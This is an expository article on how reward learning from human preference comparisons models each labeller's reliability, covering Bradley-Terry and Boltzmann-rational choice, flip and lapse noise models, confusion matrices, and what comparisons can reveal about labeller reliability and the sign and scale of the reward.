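# Inferring how reliable each labeller is when rewards are learned from human preferences

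## Learning a reward from comparisons that contain mistakes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. People choose the better of two outputs from the system. A program fits a numerical score, the reward, to many such choices, and the system then learns to produce outputs with a high reward. Developers use the method to make language models follow instructions, and roboticists use it to teach robots movements that are easier to recognise than to demonstrate.

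The people who choose between outputs are called labellers, annotators, raters, workers or teachers. Some make more mistakes than others, so every method of learning a reward from their choices includes an assumption about how often, and in what way, a labeller picks the worse output. Most systems use the same noise model for every labeller. Fewer estimate each labeller's reliability separately, and a few of those let it change over time.

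### From one choice to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of language models' answers. The question was whether the model knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The labeller preferred GPT-4's answer, presumably rightly, since Zuma left office in 2018. Someone who did not follow South African politics and liked short answers could easily have preferred Flan-T5-XXL's.

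A single choice of this kind carries little information. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI turned a large number of them into InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions:

1. Labellers wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
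2. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. On these comparisons the developers trained a reward model, which is a language model with its final layer replaced so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and a response.
3. The language model generated responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, made high-scoring responses more probable. The result is the trained policy, the rule that gives each possible response its probability.

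About 40 contractors did the labelling, and the reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts. The third step uses no human labels, so nobody corrects errors the reward model learned from the labellers.

The labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. If all comparisons were equally hard and each labeller independently picked the better response with the same probability p, two labellers would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 72.6% would then correspond to a p of about 0.84, or about one wrong choice in six. This is only a rough indication of the error rate, because comparisons vary in difficulty and people differ in what they value.

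### Why a choice model needs noise

The reward gap d is the reward of the first item minus the reward of the second. The simplest rule is that a labeller always chooses the item with the higher reward. If ten people compare the two answers about South Africa and eight choose Ramaphosa, no reward can produce that outcome under this error-free rule.

The likelihood is the probability that a model, with its parameters set to particular values, assigns to the observed data. Under the error-free rule, the likelihood of eight choices against two is zero for every reward. If each person instead picks the Ramaphosa answer with probability p, the likelihood of the ten choices in the order they came is p⁸(1 − p)², which is highest at p = 0.8. Maximum-likelihood estimation, the standard way of fitting a reward model, finds the parameter values that maximize the likelihood.

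Labelling mistakes also carry information about the size of a reward gap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that an error-free labeller's choices reveal only the order of the items. But a noisy labeller errs more often when the two items are closer in reward, so a split of eight to two suggests a smaller gap than a split of 99 to one.

How much the size matters is debatable. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model need only put responses in the right order, because any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same best response. This is true when a system picks the top-scoring response out of several, but not in the third training step above, where the algorithm weighs reward against a penalty for changing the language model too much, so doubling every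 reward would change the outcome.

### The Bradley-Terry and Boltzmann-rational models

The usual way to let the error rate depend on the gap is the Bradley-Terry model. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two items, then

P(first chosen) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(d), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at d = 0. Its inverse is the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the odds of a choice. In the Bradley-Terry model, the logit equals the reward gap. The ten judgements about South Africa split eight to two, so the estimated gap is log 4, or about 1.39.

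The Boltzmann-rational model adds one parameter:

P(first chosen) = σ(β·d).

The logit is now β·d, and β is the reliability parameter, which sets how closely a labeller's choices follow the reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use the same form for many kinds of human behaviour besides comparisons, such as demonstrating a task to a robot or switching it off. For a comparison with a reward gap of 1 the formula gives these chances:

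| β | Logit | Chance of choosing the better item | Chance of choosing the worse item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A labeller with β = 0 chooses at random. As β grows without limit, the errors vanish and each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen item must have at least as much reward as the other. A negative β describes someone who tends to choose the worse item. The error rate depends on both the labeller and the comparison. If the labeller with β = 4 gets a harder comparison, with a gap of only 0.25, the logit falls to 1, so this labeller errs as often as one with β = 1 does on the easier pair.

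*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who in 1929 gave each player in a tournament a positive strength and made two players' chances of winning a match proportional to their strengths. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised the model in 1952. The reward in the modern version is the logarithm of Zermelo's strength. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that the relative chance of choosing one option over another should not depend on which other options are available, an axiom that leads to the same formula.

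The same formula can be derived from errors in perception, which is more helpful for thinking about labellers. Suppose a person perceives each item's reward with a random error and chooses whichever item seems better. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side), the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, and the chance of choosing the first item is σ(d/b), where b is the scale of the errors. So β is 1/b, and a labeller whose perception is half as noisy has twice the β. Gaussian errors give Thurstone's 1927 model, whose curve has nearly the same shape. Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann form without modelling perception. They assume only that a person's choice is on average within some margin of the best, and find that a wider margin means a lower β.

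Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought the model into deep reinforcement learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their labellers compared pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. Christiano and colleagues summed the predicted rewards over each clip and applied σ to the difference between the two sums. They compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win. They also assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, because people still make mistakes when the better clip is obvious. Much of the later work left out this adjustment.

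### What standard training leaves out

For each comparison the training data of a language model's reward model holds the prompt x, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs to minimise the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

which amounts to maximising the Bradley-Terry likelihood. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same three items and the same loss. The practice is still current: Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, reports that almost everyone reduces labels to a chosen and a rejected response for this loss, even where labellers gave graded answers.

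The standard loss has no term for the person who made each choice, and it multiplies the reward gap by 1, so it in effect assumes that every labeller has β = 1. Using the same β for everyone matters because it gives a choice by a labeller with β = 0 the same weight as a choice by the most careful labeller. When β = 0, the choice has a likelihood of one half whatever the rewards are, so a fit that accounted for this would ignore it. The particular value of the shared β is harmless, because the reward model can compensate for a different one by rescaling all its rewards.

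The data contain little repetition to average such errors away. Sun and colleagues note that people had compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times in a public chatbot arena, whereas in reward modelling each response typically appears in only one comparison. The reward model can still learn, because it computes rewards from features that many responses share, but a second labeller may never have seen the pair that the first one got wrong.

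Developers try to deal with reliability before training starts. Ouyang and colleagues chose their contractors with a screening test, but agreement was no lower in a separate group who took no such test and agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. The longer preprint of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also contains some evidence in favour of pooling comparisons from different labellers. The team divided its labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices of the group left out, against 72.4% for the labellers they had trained on, so what a reward model learns from some labellers carries over to others. These group averages would hide any differences in reliability between individuals within a group.

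### The other β

Many papers, including the InstructGPT preprint and the one by Rafailov and colleagues, use the letter β for a setting unrelated to labellers, written here as λ. In the third step of training, the algorithm maximises the expected reward minus λ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from that of a reference model, usually the model from the first step. Developers choose λ, the KL weight. Raising it keeps the policy closer to the reference model but limits how much reward the policy can gain.

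In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, the confusion is easy to fall into. They show that the best policy under the KL penalty gives a response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(r/λ). One can turn this around and express the reward through the policy. With ρ for the logarithm of a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference, the reward gap between two responses to the same prompt is λ·(ρ_w − ρ_l). Putting that into the Bradley-Terry model gives

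P(y_w chosen) = σ(λ·(ρ_w − ρ_l)),

and DPO trains the policy directly on this likelihood, without a separate reward model. Written with β in place of λ, the formula looks just like the Boltzmann-rational model with a reliability parameter. It is not: the labeller's slope in it is still 1. A version with unequal labellers would need both numbers, σ(β·λ·(ρ_w − ρ_l)). Liu and colleagues use β in both senses within a few pages, first for the KL weight in DPO and then for an annotator's reliability.

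### Learning about the labeller

Bayes' rule connects a choice to what one should believe after seeing it. The probability of a hypothesis after an observation is proportional to its probability before, times the likelihood of the observation under that hypothesis. Take a labeller who is either careful (β = 4) or choosing at random (β = 0), and give each possibility a probability of one half. The labeller now judges an anchor comparison, one whose reward gap is known, here 1. If the choice is correct, the probability that the labeller is careful becomes

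(0.5 × 0.982) / (0.5 × 0.982 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.66.

If the choice is wrong, 0.018 replaces 0.982 and the probability drops to about 0.03. One mistake on an easy comparison changes the probability much more than one correct answer does, because a person choosing at random is right half the time.

Jeon and colleagues apply the rule in the other direction, taking β as given and updating a belief about the reward after each choice. Each direction assumes the quantity that the other infers, but in ordinary preference data neither the reward gaps nor the labellers' reliabilities are known beforehand.

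### Three ways to treat reliability

Methods for learning a reward differ in how much of this problem they address. One option is to fix a single noise level for all labellers, as the standard loss does with σ(d). This approach doesn't require a record of who labelled each comparison.

Another option is to estimate a constant βⱼ for each labeller j, who then chooses the first item with probability σ(βⱼ·d). Liu and colleagues describe this as a common way to model differences between annotators, but object that one number per person can be too coarse, because a person may be much more reliable on some kinds of prompt than on others. The number is also hard to estimate. In 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* described finding a practical method as an open challenge, noting that calibration against a known reward, as in the anchor comparison above, is not feasible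 for most tasks.

The remaining option is to track the parameter over time, replacing βⱼ with βⱼ,ₜ. The same survey suggests that it may rise as labellers become familiar with a task, or fall as they get tired or bored. Yet a change in someone's choices need not reflect a change in β. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person who is still learning what is good. The person's β stays constant while their estimate of the reward moves towards the true one. Their total error grows more slowly than the number of choices, so the average error approaches zero. To an observer, the person seems increasingly reliable. A method that tracks only β would attribute this improvement to steadier choosing rather than to the person's better estimate of the reward.

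## The ways in which a labeller can err

The reliability parameter β describes a labeller who looks at both items and misjudges how good they are. It poorly describes one who judges well but occasionally clicks the wrong button, or who guesses on one comparison in ten. Labellers of these two kinds can have the same overall error rate but err on different comparisons. This matters because a mistake on an easy comparison can distort the learned reward far more than a mistake on a hard one.

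### Noisy perception

The Boltzmann-rational model is a slope model because β is the slope of the logit against the reward gap. The idea that errors come from perception goes back to Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He noted that a person who compares the same two handwriting specimens several times doesn't always prefer the same one, and concluded that the perceived excellence of a specimen fluctuates around a most common value.

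Thurstone defined his scale so that these fluctuations follow a normal distribution. In the simplest of his five cases, Case V, every item's fluctuations have the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of measurement. If they are also independent, the difference between two perceived values has a standard deviation of √2, and

P(first chosen) = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Thurstone thought this case good enough for "rather coarse scaling". In his fuller versions each item has its own spread, since some specimens are harder to judge than others, but the formula contains no parameter for the observer.

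Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, let the spread of the errors differ between labellers. In their model, labeller j perceives each item's reward plus an error divided by βⱼ. The probability that the labeller prefers one item to another is then σ(βⱼ·d) for Gumbel errors and Φ(βⱼ·d/√2) for normal errors, where d is the first item's reward minus the second's.

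The two curves are hard to distinguish on difficult comparisons. If the logistic curve has β = 1 and the normal curve is scaled to be equally steep at d = 0, both give an error rate of about 27% at a gap of 1. At a gap of 5, the logistic curve gives 0.67% and the normal curve 0.09%. Under either curve, any labeller with a positive β makes almost no mistakes once the gap is large enough.

### Wrong reports

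Real labellers do make mistakes on easy comparisons. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, allowed for this in Crowd-BT, a method for ranking items from comparisons by paid online workers. In their model a preference first arises according to the Bradley-Terry model. The labeller then reports it correctly with probability q and reports the opposite otherwise:

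P(first chosen) = q·σ(d) + (1 − q)·σ(−d).

The flip probability is 1 − q for every comparison. The probability that the labeller chooses the first item is about one half when the items are nearly equal, whatever q is, and about q when the first item is far better.

A labeller with q = 1, whom Chen and colleagues call perfect, still follows the Bradley-Terry model and picks the worse item 27% of the time when the two rewards differ by 1. No value of q describes a more accurate labeller. At q = 0.5 the formula gives each choice a probability of one half whatever the rewards are, so the choices of a spammer, who answers at random to collect the pay, have no effect on the fitted reward.

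Jin and colleagues object that flipping doesn't belong to the same family as Thurstone's perceptual errors. A labeller who ranks five items by how good each one seems fits naturally into a perceptual model, but it isn't obvious what flipping a ranking of five would mean. The objection is reasonable when labellers rank several responses at once, but weaker for single comparisons, where clicking the wrong button is an ordinary mistake.

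### Lapses

Some labellers stop paying attention for a moment and guess. If a labeller answers a share ℓ of comparisons at random and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model, then

P(first chosen) = (1 − ℓ)·σ(d) + ℓ/2.

Christiano and colleagues adjusted for random answers by using this formula with ℓ = 0.1 for every labeller. This keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%, however large the gap.

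When q is at least 1/2, the flip model is the same as a lapse model with ℓ = 2(1 − q). The proof takes two lines. Since σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d),

q·σ(d) + (1 − q)·σ(−d) = (2q − 1)·σ(d) + (1 − q).

Substituting ℓ = 2(1 − q) into the lapse formula gives 1 − ℓ = 2q − 1 and ℓ/2 = 1 − q, so the lapse and flip formulas agree for every d. As q goes from 1/2 to 1, ℓ goes from 1 to 0, so each flip model in this range matches exactly one lapse model. If q is below 1/2, ℓ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible because guessing cannot make someone wrong more than half the time.

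The factor of two arises because a random answer agrees half the time with what the labeller would have chosen. The 10% lapse rate of Christiano and colleagues is therefore equivalent to Crowd-BT with q = 0.95 for every labeller. Even with unlimited data, it is impossible to tell from the choices alone whether a labeller guessed on 10% of the comparisons or clicked the wrong button on 5%.

A labeller can also have noisy perception and lapse as well:

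P(first chosen) = (1 − ℓ)·σ(β·d) + ℓ/2.

*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, simulates human teachers in this way. It draws a preference from a slope model and then flips it with probability ε, which is equivalent to a lapse rate of 2ε. Earlier studies tested their methods with simulated teachers who never made mistakes.

### Confusion matrices

A different tradition leaves out the reward gap. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied patient records, in which any entry may be wrong and nobody knows the true answer. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, in the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, describes their model. Each item has an unknown true category, and each category has a prevalence, its share of all items. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table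 with the probability of every possible answer for every true category.

Applied to comparisons, the true categories are "first item better" and "second item better". Someone who leans towards the first item might have this matrix:

| Truth | Picks first | Picks second |
|---|---|---|
| First item better | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second item better | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Suppose the better item is equally likely to come first or second. If this labeller picks the first item, that item is the better one with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If the labeller picks the second, the probability is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1) ≈ 0.88, because the choice went against the labeller's leaning toward the first item.

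If a labeller treats both screen positions alike, the two rows of the matrix mirror each other, and a single number, the probability of flipping the true order, describes the labeller's errors. This flip model cannot represent a bias toward one position. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019) point out in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* that Crowd-BT gives labellers who answer by position a q near 0.5, so their answers contribute nothing to its estimates.

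The weakness of the confusion matrix is that it treats a labeller as equally accurate on every comparison. A labeller with β = 1 who gets only comparisons with a gap of 1 is right 73% of the time. One with β = 0.5 who gets only comparisons with a gap of 4 is right 88% of the time and would look more reliable. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, address this by giving each item further parameters, including its difficulty and how well it separates good raters from bad ones.

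*Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2018) models each pair of items as having one hidden true order, whose probability is a logistic function of the difference between the items' features. Every labeller sees this order and flips it with a probability specific to that labeller. In a second version of the model, the flip probability also depends on the pair.

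In Crowd-BT, each choice involves a fresh Bradley-Terry draw, so two labellers with q = 1 who compare the same pair at a reward gap of 1 agree only 61% of the time. Under Gupta and Narayanan's model, two labellers who never flip always agree. When each pair has only one label, as is typical in reward modelling, the two models assign the same probability to the data and differ only in interpretation. In Crowd-BT the labellers' preferences are noisy, while in Gupta and Narayanan's model the true order is fixed and the features predict it imperfectly.

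### Labellers who reverse their answers

Some labellers are wrong more often than chance, and not always out of malice. Chen and colleagues mention people who misunderstood the labelling criteria. A rater who thinks the task is to mark the worse response would give the same answers as one who marks it maliciously.

In the slope model, a labeller who tends to prefer the item with the lower reward has a negative β. Jin and colleagues derive this by supposing that the labeller scores each item as a constant minus its true reward, which changes the sign of every reward gap. The size of β measures how consistent the labeller is, and its sign shows whether they favour the better or the worse item. Allowing negative values also makes the computation easier. With 50 labellers, a program can adjust 50 signed numbers step by step instead of trying all 2⁵⁰ possible sets of reversed labellers.

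In the flip model, a labeller who tends to reverse preferences has a q below 1/2. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) interprets Crowd-BT as a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models, one with rewards r and the other with rewards −r. Its own slope model restricts β to between −1 and 1. The upper limit excludes nothing essential, because larger rewards can compensate for a smaller β.

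The two models agree at three points:

| Labeller | Slope model | Flip model | Chance of choosing the first item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the Bradley-Terry model | β = 1 | q = 1 | σ(d) |
| Chooses at random | β = 0 | q = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reverses Bradley-Terry choices | β = −1 | q = 0 | σ(−d) |

Between these points, q and β describe different behaviour. A labeller with q = 0.2 is right about 20% of the time even on very easy comparisons. A labeller with β = −0.5 is right 27% of the time at a gap of 2 but only 8% at a gap of 5.

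Some measures of reliability cannot represent a labeller who tends to choose the worse option. Chen and colleagues criticise an earlier approach that described labellers by the variance of their errors. A larger variance brings a labeller's choices closer to random, but it cannot make them wrong more than half the time.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, argue that filtering out reversed labellers wastes good data. A labeller with β = −4 is as informative as one with β = 4 if the sign is known. Comparisons alone do not determine the sign, so the paper assumes that reliable labellers outnumber reversed ones.

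### The easy-comparison test

Suppose labeller A has noisy perception, with β = 0.5, and labeller B follows the flip model with q = 0.8. These are their chances of choosing the better item:

| Reward gap | A: σ(0.5·d) | B: 0.8·σ(d) + 0.2·σ(−d) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

At the two smaller gaps, the labellers have almost the same error rate. In a hundred comparisons at a gap of 2, each would make about 27 mistakes. At a gap of 5, A would make about 8 and B about 20. A's error rate keeps falling as the comparisons get easier, while B's levels off at the flip probability.

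Easy comparisons distinguish the two models much better than hard ones. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the observed choices under one model by their probability under the other. If A's choices come from the slope model, 50 comparisons at a gap of 5 typically favour it over the flip model by about 23 to 1. Reaching the same ratio at a gap of 0.5 would take about 12,000 comparisons. These figures assume that the gaps are known, as they are for anchor comparisons, and that the only candidates are the two models with exactly these parameters.

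Whether a comparison is easy depends on the labeller. For A, a gap of 2 gives a logit of only 1, so mistakes are still common. For a labeller with β = 4, the same gap gives a logit of 8, and even a few mistakes in a hundred would be strong evidence of lapses.

Ordinary training data may contain few comparisons easy enough to distinguish lapses from noisy perception. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the predictions varied most. This saves labour, but it tends to skip pairs on which all the predictors confidently agree, which would be the most useful for distinguishing the two kinds of error.

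### What one mistake does to the reward

Suppose a labeller rejects an item whose estimated reward is much higher than the alternative's. The estimated gap may be too large, or the labeller may have made a mistake. The noise model determines how strongly the choice counts as evidence that the gap is too large.

The loss on a single choice is −log P, where P is the probability that the model gives to that choice. Its slope with respect to the gap measures how hard the mistake pulls the estimated gap down. The pull of one mistaken choice is as follows, with the normal curve scaled as before and β = 1 elsewhere:

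| Estimated gap | Normal errors | Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry with 10% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.006 |

If errors are normally distributed, a mistaken choice pulls harder on the learned reward as the gap in reward between the two options grows, so the most absurd mistakes distort the reward most. In the Bradley-Terry model, the pull levels off at 1. If the model allows for lapses, the pull fades almost to nothing at large gaps, because a lapse then explains the choice much better than a small difference in reward does.

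Under the Bradley-Terry model, a mistake at a reward gap of 8 has a loss of 8.0. With 10% lapses, the loss can never exceed −log 0.05, or about 3.0. This limit makes the lapse model robust, because a few careless answers cannot outweigh many careful ones. The flip model with q = 0.95 is the same model, so it has the same limit. A confusion matrix does not include the reward gap, so a mistake on an easy comparison counts as much as one on a hard comparison.

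If the program also estimates the labeller's reliability, the mistake changes that estimate too. Hosseini and colleagues work out the effect for the slope model. Each choice moves β by an amount proportional to the prediction error times the reward gap, so a mistake on an easy comparison has a large effect because both factors are large. At β = 1 and a gap of 5, a mistake lowers β by 4.97 units and a correct answer raises it by 0.033. It therefore takes 148 correct answers to offset one mistake, compared with 17 in the flip model with q = 0.95.

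This makes the slope model underestimate the reliability of careful people who occasionally slip. Take a labeller with β = 4 who answers 10% of comparisons at random. At a gap of 5, this labeller is right 95% of the time. A slope model without lapses can match that accuracy only with β ≈ 0.59, which implies an accuracy of 57% at a gap of 0.5, where the labeller's real accuracy is 84%. The slips on easy comparisons make the labeller's judgements on hard ones look almost worthless, although those judgements carry the most information about close calls.

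However, discounting surprising answers can make a wrong reward estimate harder to correct. The estimated gap between two items may be wrong, especially early in training or on unfamiliar items. If the reward model scores the worse item 8 points higher, every correct choice looks like a mistake on an easy comparison. With a 10% lapse rate, a hundred such choices together have less influence on the estimate than a single one does under the Bradley-Terry model.

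## What comparisons can and cannot reveal about reliability

Most of the calculations above started from a known reward gap, which ordinary preference data do not include. A labeller who picks one response over another 73% of the time could be a careful judge of two similar responses or a careless judge of two very different ones. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. A labeller's β is not identifiable from that labeller's comparisons alone, but the ratio between two labellers' β values is, provided that both judge by the same reward and their comparisons overlap.

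### One labeller alone

The logit is β·d, so a labeller with β = 1 picks the better item 88.1% of the time when the reward gap d is 2, and a labeller with β = 4 is equally accurate when the gap is 0.5. More generally, multiplying the rewards r by any positive number c and dividing β by c leaves the likelihood of any data unchanged, which is called the scale ambiguity.

Comparing more items doesn't help, because the same c rescales all their rewards. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes the problem using Fisher information, a measure of how precisely an observation can determine a parameter. For one comparison with β and d both unknown, the information is a two-by-two matrix of rank one, so the comparison provides information only about the product β·d. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) defines two models of a person's priorities as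 indistinguishable if a change in β is enough to make their choice probabilities match.

Two labellers from different datasets can both have an estimated β of 3 without being equally reliable. The estimates are comparable only if both fits measure reward on the same scale.

The rewards also have a shift ambiguity, since adding the same constant to all of them leaves the gaps between them unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless, and programs remove it by convention. Fang and colleagues give the two usual choices, which are to set one item's reward to zero or to make all the rewards sum to zero. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, recommend the second because it minimises the total variance of the estimates. With the first, a poorly chosen reference item makes the estimates for all the other items more uncertain.

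### Two labellers who share a reward

Suppose two labellers judge the same two pairs of responses many times, with these results:

| | A over B | Logit | B over C | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | 88.1% | 2.0 | 73.1% | 1.0 |
| Labeller 2 | 73.1% | 1.0 | 62.2% | 0.5 |

Under the shared-reward assumption, the gap between A and B is the same for both labellers, so it cancels when one logit is divided by the other:

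(β₁·d) / (β₂·d) = β₁/β₂.

The ratio is 2.0/1.0 = 2 on the first pair and 1.0/0.5 = 2 on the second, so labeller 1 has twice the β of labeller 2, whatever the rewards are. Dividing along a row instead shows that the reward gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C. The absolute values are still unknown, because the two β could be 2 and 1 with gaps of 1 and 0.5, or 0.2 and 0.1 with gaps of 10 and 5.

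The same argument works for any number of labellers and pairs. If the logits are arranged in a table with a row for each labeller j and a column for each pair, every entry is βⱼ times the gap for that pair. Each row is therefore a multiple of every other row, which means the table has rank one. Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024), in *Relatively Rational*, use this fact to estimate the ratios of the labellers' β from their choices, without calibration data, provided the labellers share the same rewards.

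The rank-one structure can also be tested. In any block of two rows and two columns, the products along the two diagonals must be equal, as they are here (2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0 × 1.0). If labeller 2 had instead preferred B to C 73.1% of the time, the ratio would be 2 on the first pair and 1 on the second, and no choice of β and rewards could produce both. At least one assumption would have to be wrong, but the unequal ratios alone would not show whether the labellers valued different things, someone's β had changed between the two pairs, or their errors did not follow the slope model.

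The check needs at least two pairs, because some ratio always fits a single pair. It also needs a lot of data. With a hundred choices behind each of the four percentages, the two ratios would have to differ by a factor of almost three before the difference was clearly not due to chance. Smaller departures from the model are easy to miss. Suppose both labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model with gaps of 2 and 1, except that labeller 2 reports the opposite preference one time in five. Labeller 2 then chooses A over B 72.9% of the time and B over C 63.9% of the time, which is very close to the table above. The ratios are 2.03 and 1.76, and establishing that they differ would take roughly 5,000 choices behind each percentage.

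Zero is the only value of β that the data can determine whatever the scale of the rewards. If labeller 1 clearly prefers A to B and a third labeller splits evenly, the third labeller's β must be 0. The third labeller's choices alone would not show this, since A and B could be equally good.

### How the comparisons must overlap

Hosseini and colleagues prove a general version of the ratio argument under two conditions. The compared items must form a connected network, and so must the labellers, where a link between two labellers is a pair of items that both have judged and whose rewards differ. Labellers with β = 0 do not count towards either network. The proof then takes three steps:

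1. Two linked labellers reveal the ratio of their β, as above.
2. Multiplying ratios along a chain of links gives the ratio for any two labellers. If labeller 1 has twice the β of labeller 2, and labeller 2 three times that of labeller 3, then labeller 1 has six times that of labeller 3. All the β are now known except for one common factor.
3. Dividing each logit by the labeller's β gives the reward gap of every compared pair, and adding gaps along a path gives the gap between any two items. The rewards are now known except for the inverse of the common factor and an added constant.

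The reliability of two labellers can sometimes be compared even if they have never judged the same pair. If a labeller has compared only A with C and prefers A 81.8% of the time, the logit is 1.5. Labeller 1 has never compared A with C, but the gaps from A to B and from B to C add up, so labeller 1's logit for A over C must be 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0. The ratio is again 2. Having one item in common is not enough, because if one person compares only A with B and another compares only B with C, any difference between their logits could come from the labellers or from the gaps between the items.

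Preference data for language models usually don't meet these conditions, because most pairs of responses have only one label. An assumption about the form of the reward can replace the missing overlap. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features of a response, accuracy and brevity. Each labeller's choices then determine the product of each weight and that labeller's β. If the products are 4 and 2 for one labeller and 2 and 1 for another, the first labeller's β is twice the second's, even if the two never saw the same response.

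This inference depends on the formula for the reward. A neural network flexible enough to give each labeller's responses unrelated rewards could fit the same choices with many different ratios. Hosseini and colleagues say that sharing one reward network across labellers helps training when the labellers judge separate pairs, but that it does not prove the ratios identifiable. *ResponseRank* (2025) similarly concludes that a reward model supports meaningful comparisons only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons.

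In one set of simulations by Hosseini and colleagues, four labellers judged separate pairs, three following the true reward and one choosing at random. The estimates of β, scaled so that the largest had size 1, averaged about 0.88 for the reliable labellers and near 0 for the random one. However, the program fitted the same formula that had generated the rewards, which is rarely possible with real preferences.

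### The sign of the reward

The common factor in the proof can be negative. Replacing (β, r) with (−β, −r) leaves every product β·d unchanged, so the choices in the table fit equally well if both labellers tend to pick the worse item and C is the best of the three responses. A system trained on the reversed reward would learn to produce the worst responses it could, whereas an error in scale may only make training too cautious or too aggressive.

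Comparisons can show that labellers disagree systematically, but not which of them are right. For example, if three labellers have logits of about 2 on a pair and a fourth has −2, the fourth row of the table is a negative multiple of the others.

Hosseini and colleagues let the majority of labellers determine the sign of the reward. Their program starts with all rewards at zero and the same positive β for every labeller, so the first update counts everyone's choices equally. After that, the program raises β for labellers who agree with the reward learned so far and lowers it, if necessary below zero, for those who do not. They simulated several groups of labellers 200 times each. The program found the right sign every time with three honest labellers and one reversed one, but never with one honest labeller and three reversed ones. In groups of ten, it was right about 99% of the time when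 honest labellers outnumbered reversed ones, and no better than chance when the numbers were equal.

Both signs have the same likelihood, so the data do not favour the majority's sign. The program tends to settle on the majority's sign because of its starting point. When it started from large random rewards instead, it found the right sign in only 36% of the simulations with three honest labellers and one reversed labeller.

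A weaker assumption, that one particular labeller is honest, would also be enough. That labeller's preferences fix the sign of the reward, and the table of logits then gives the sign of everybody else's β. Knowing which item is better in one pair also works, as long as some labeller with a nonzero β judges that pair often enough. Many methods instead require every β to be positive, which amounts to assuming that nobody reverses their answers.

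### Setting the scale

The simplest way to deal with the scale ambiguity is to choose a unit. Hosseini and colleagues divide all the β by the largest in absolute size, so the most consistent labeller has a β of 1 or −1. Shejole and colleagues also normalise their estimates to pick one of the equivalent solutions. In the example above, setting the largest β to 1 gives labeller 2 a β of 0.5 and makes the gaps 2 and 1. This makes the answer unique but adds no information. If all the labellers became half as reliable, the normalised β would stay the same and the estimated rewards would halve.

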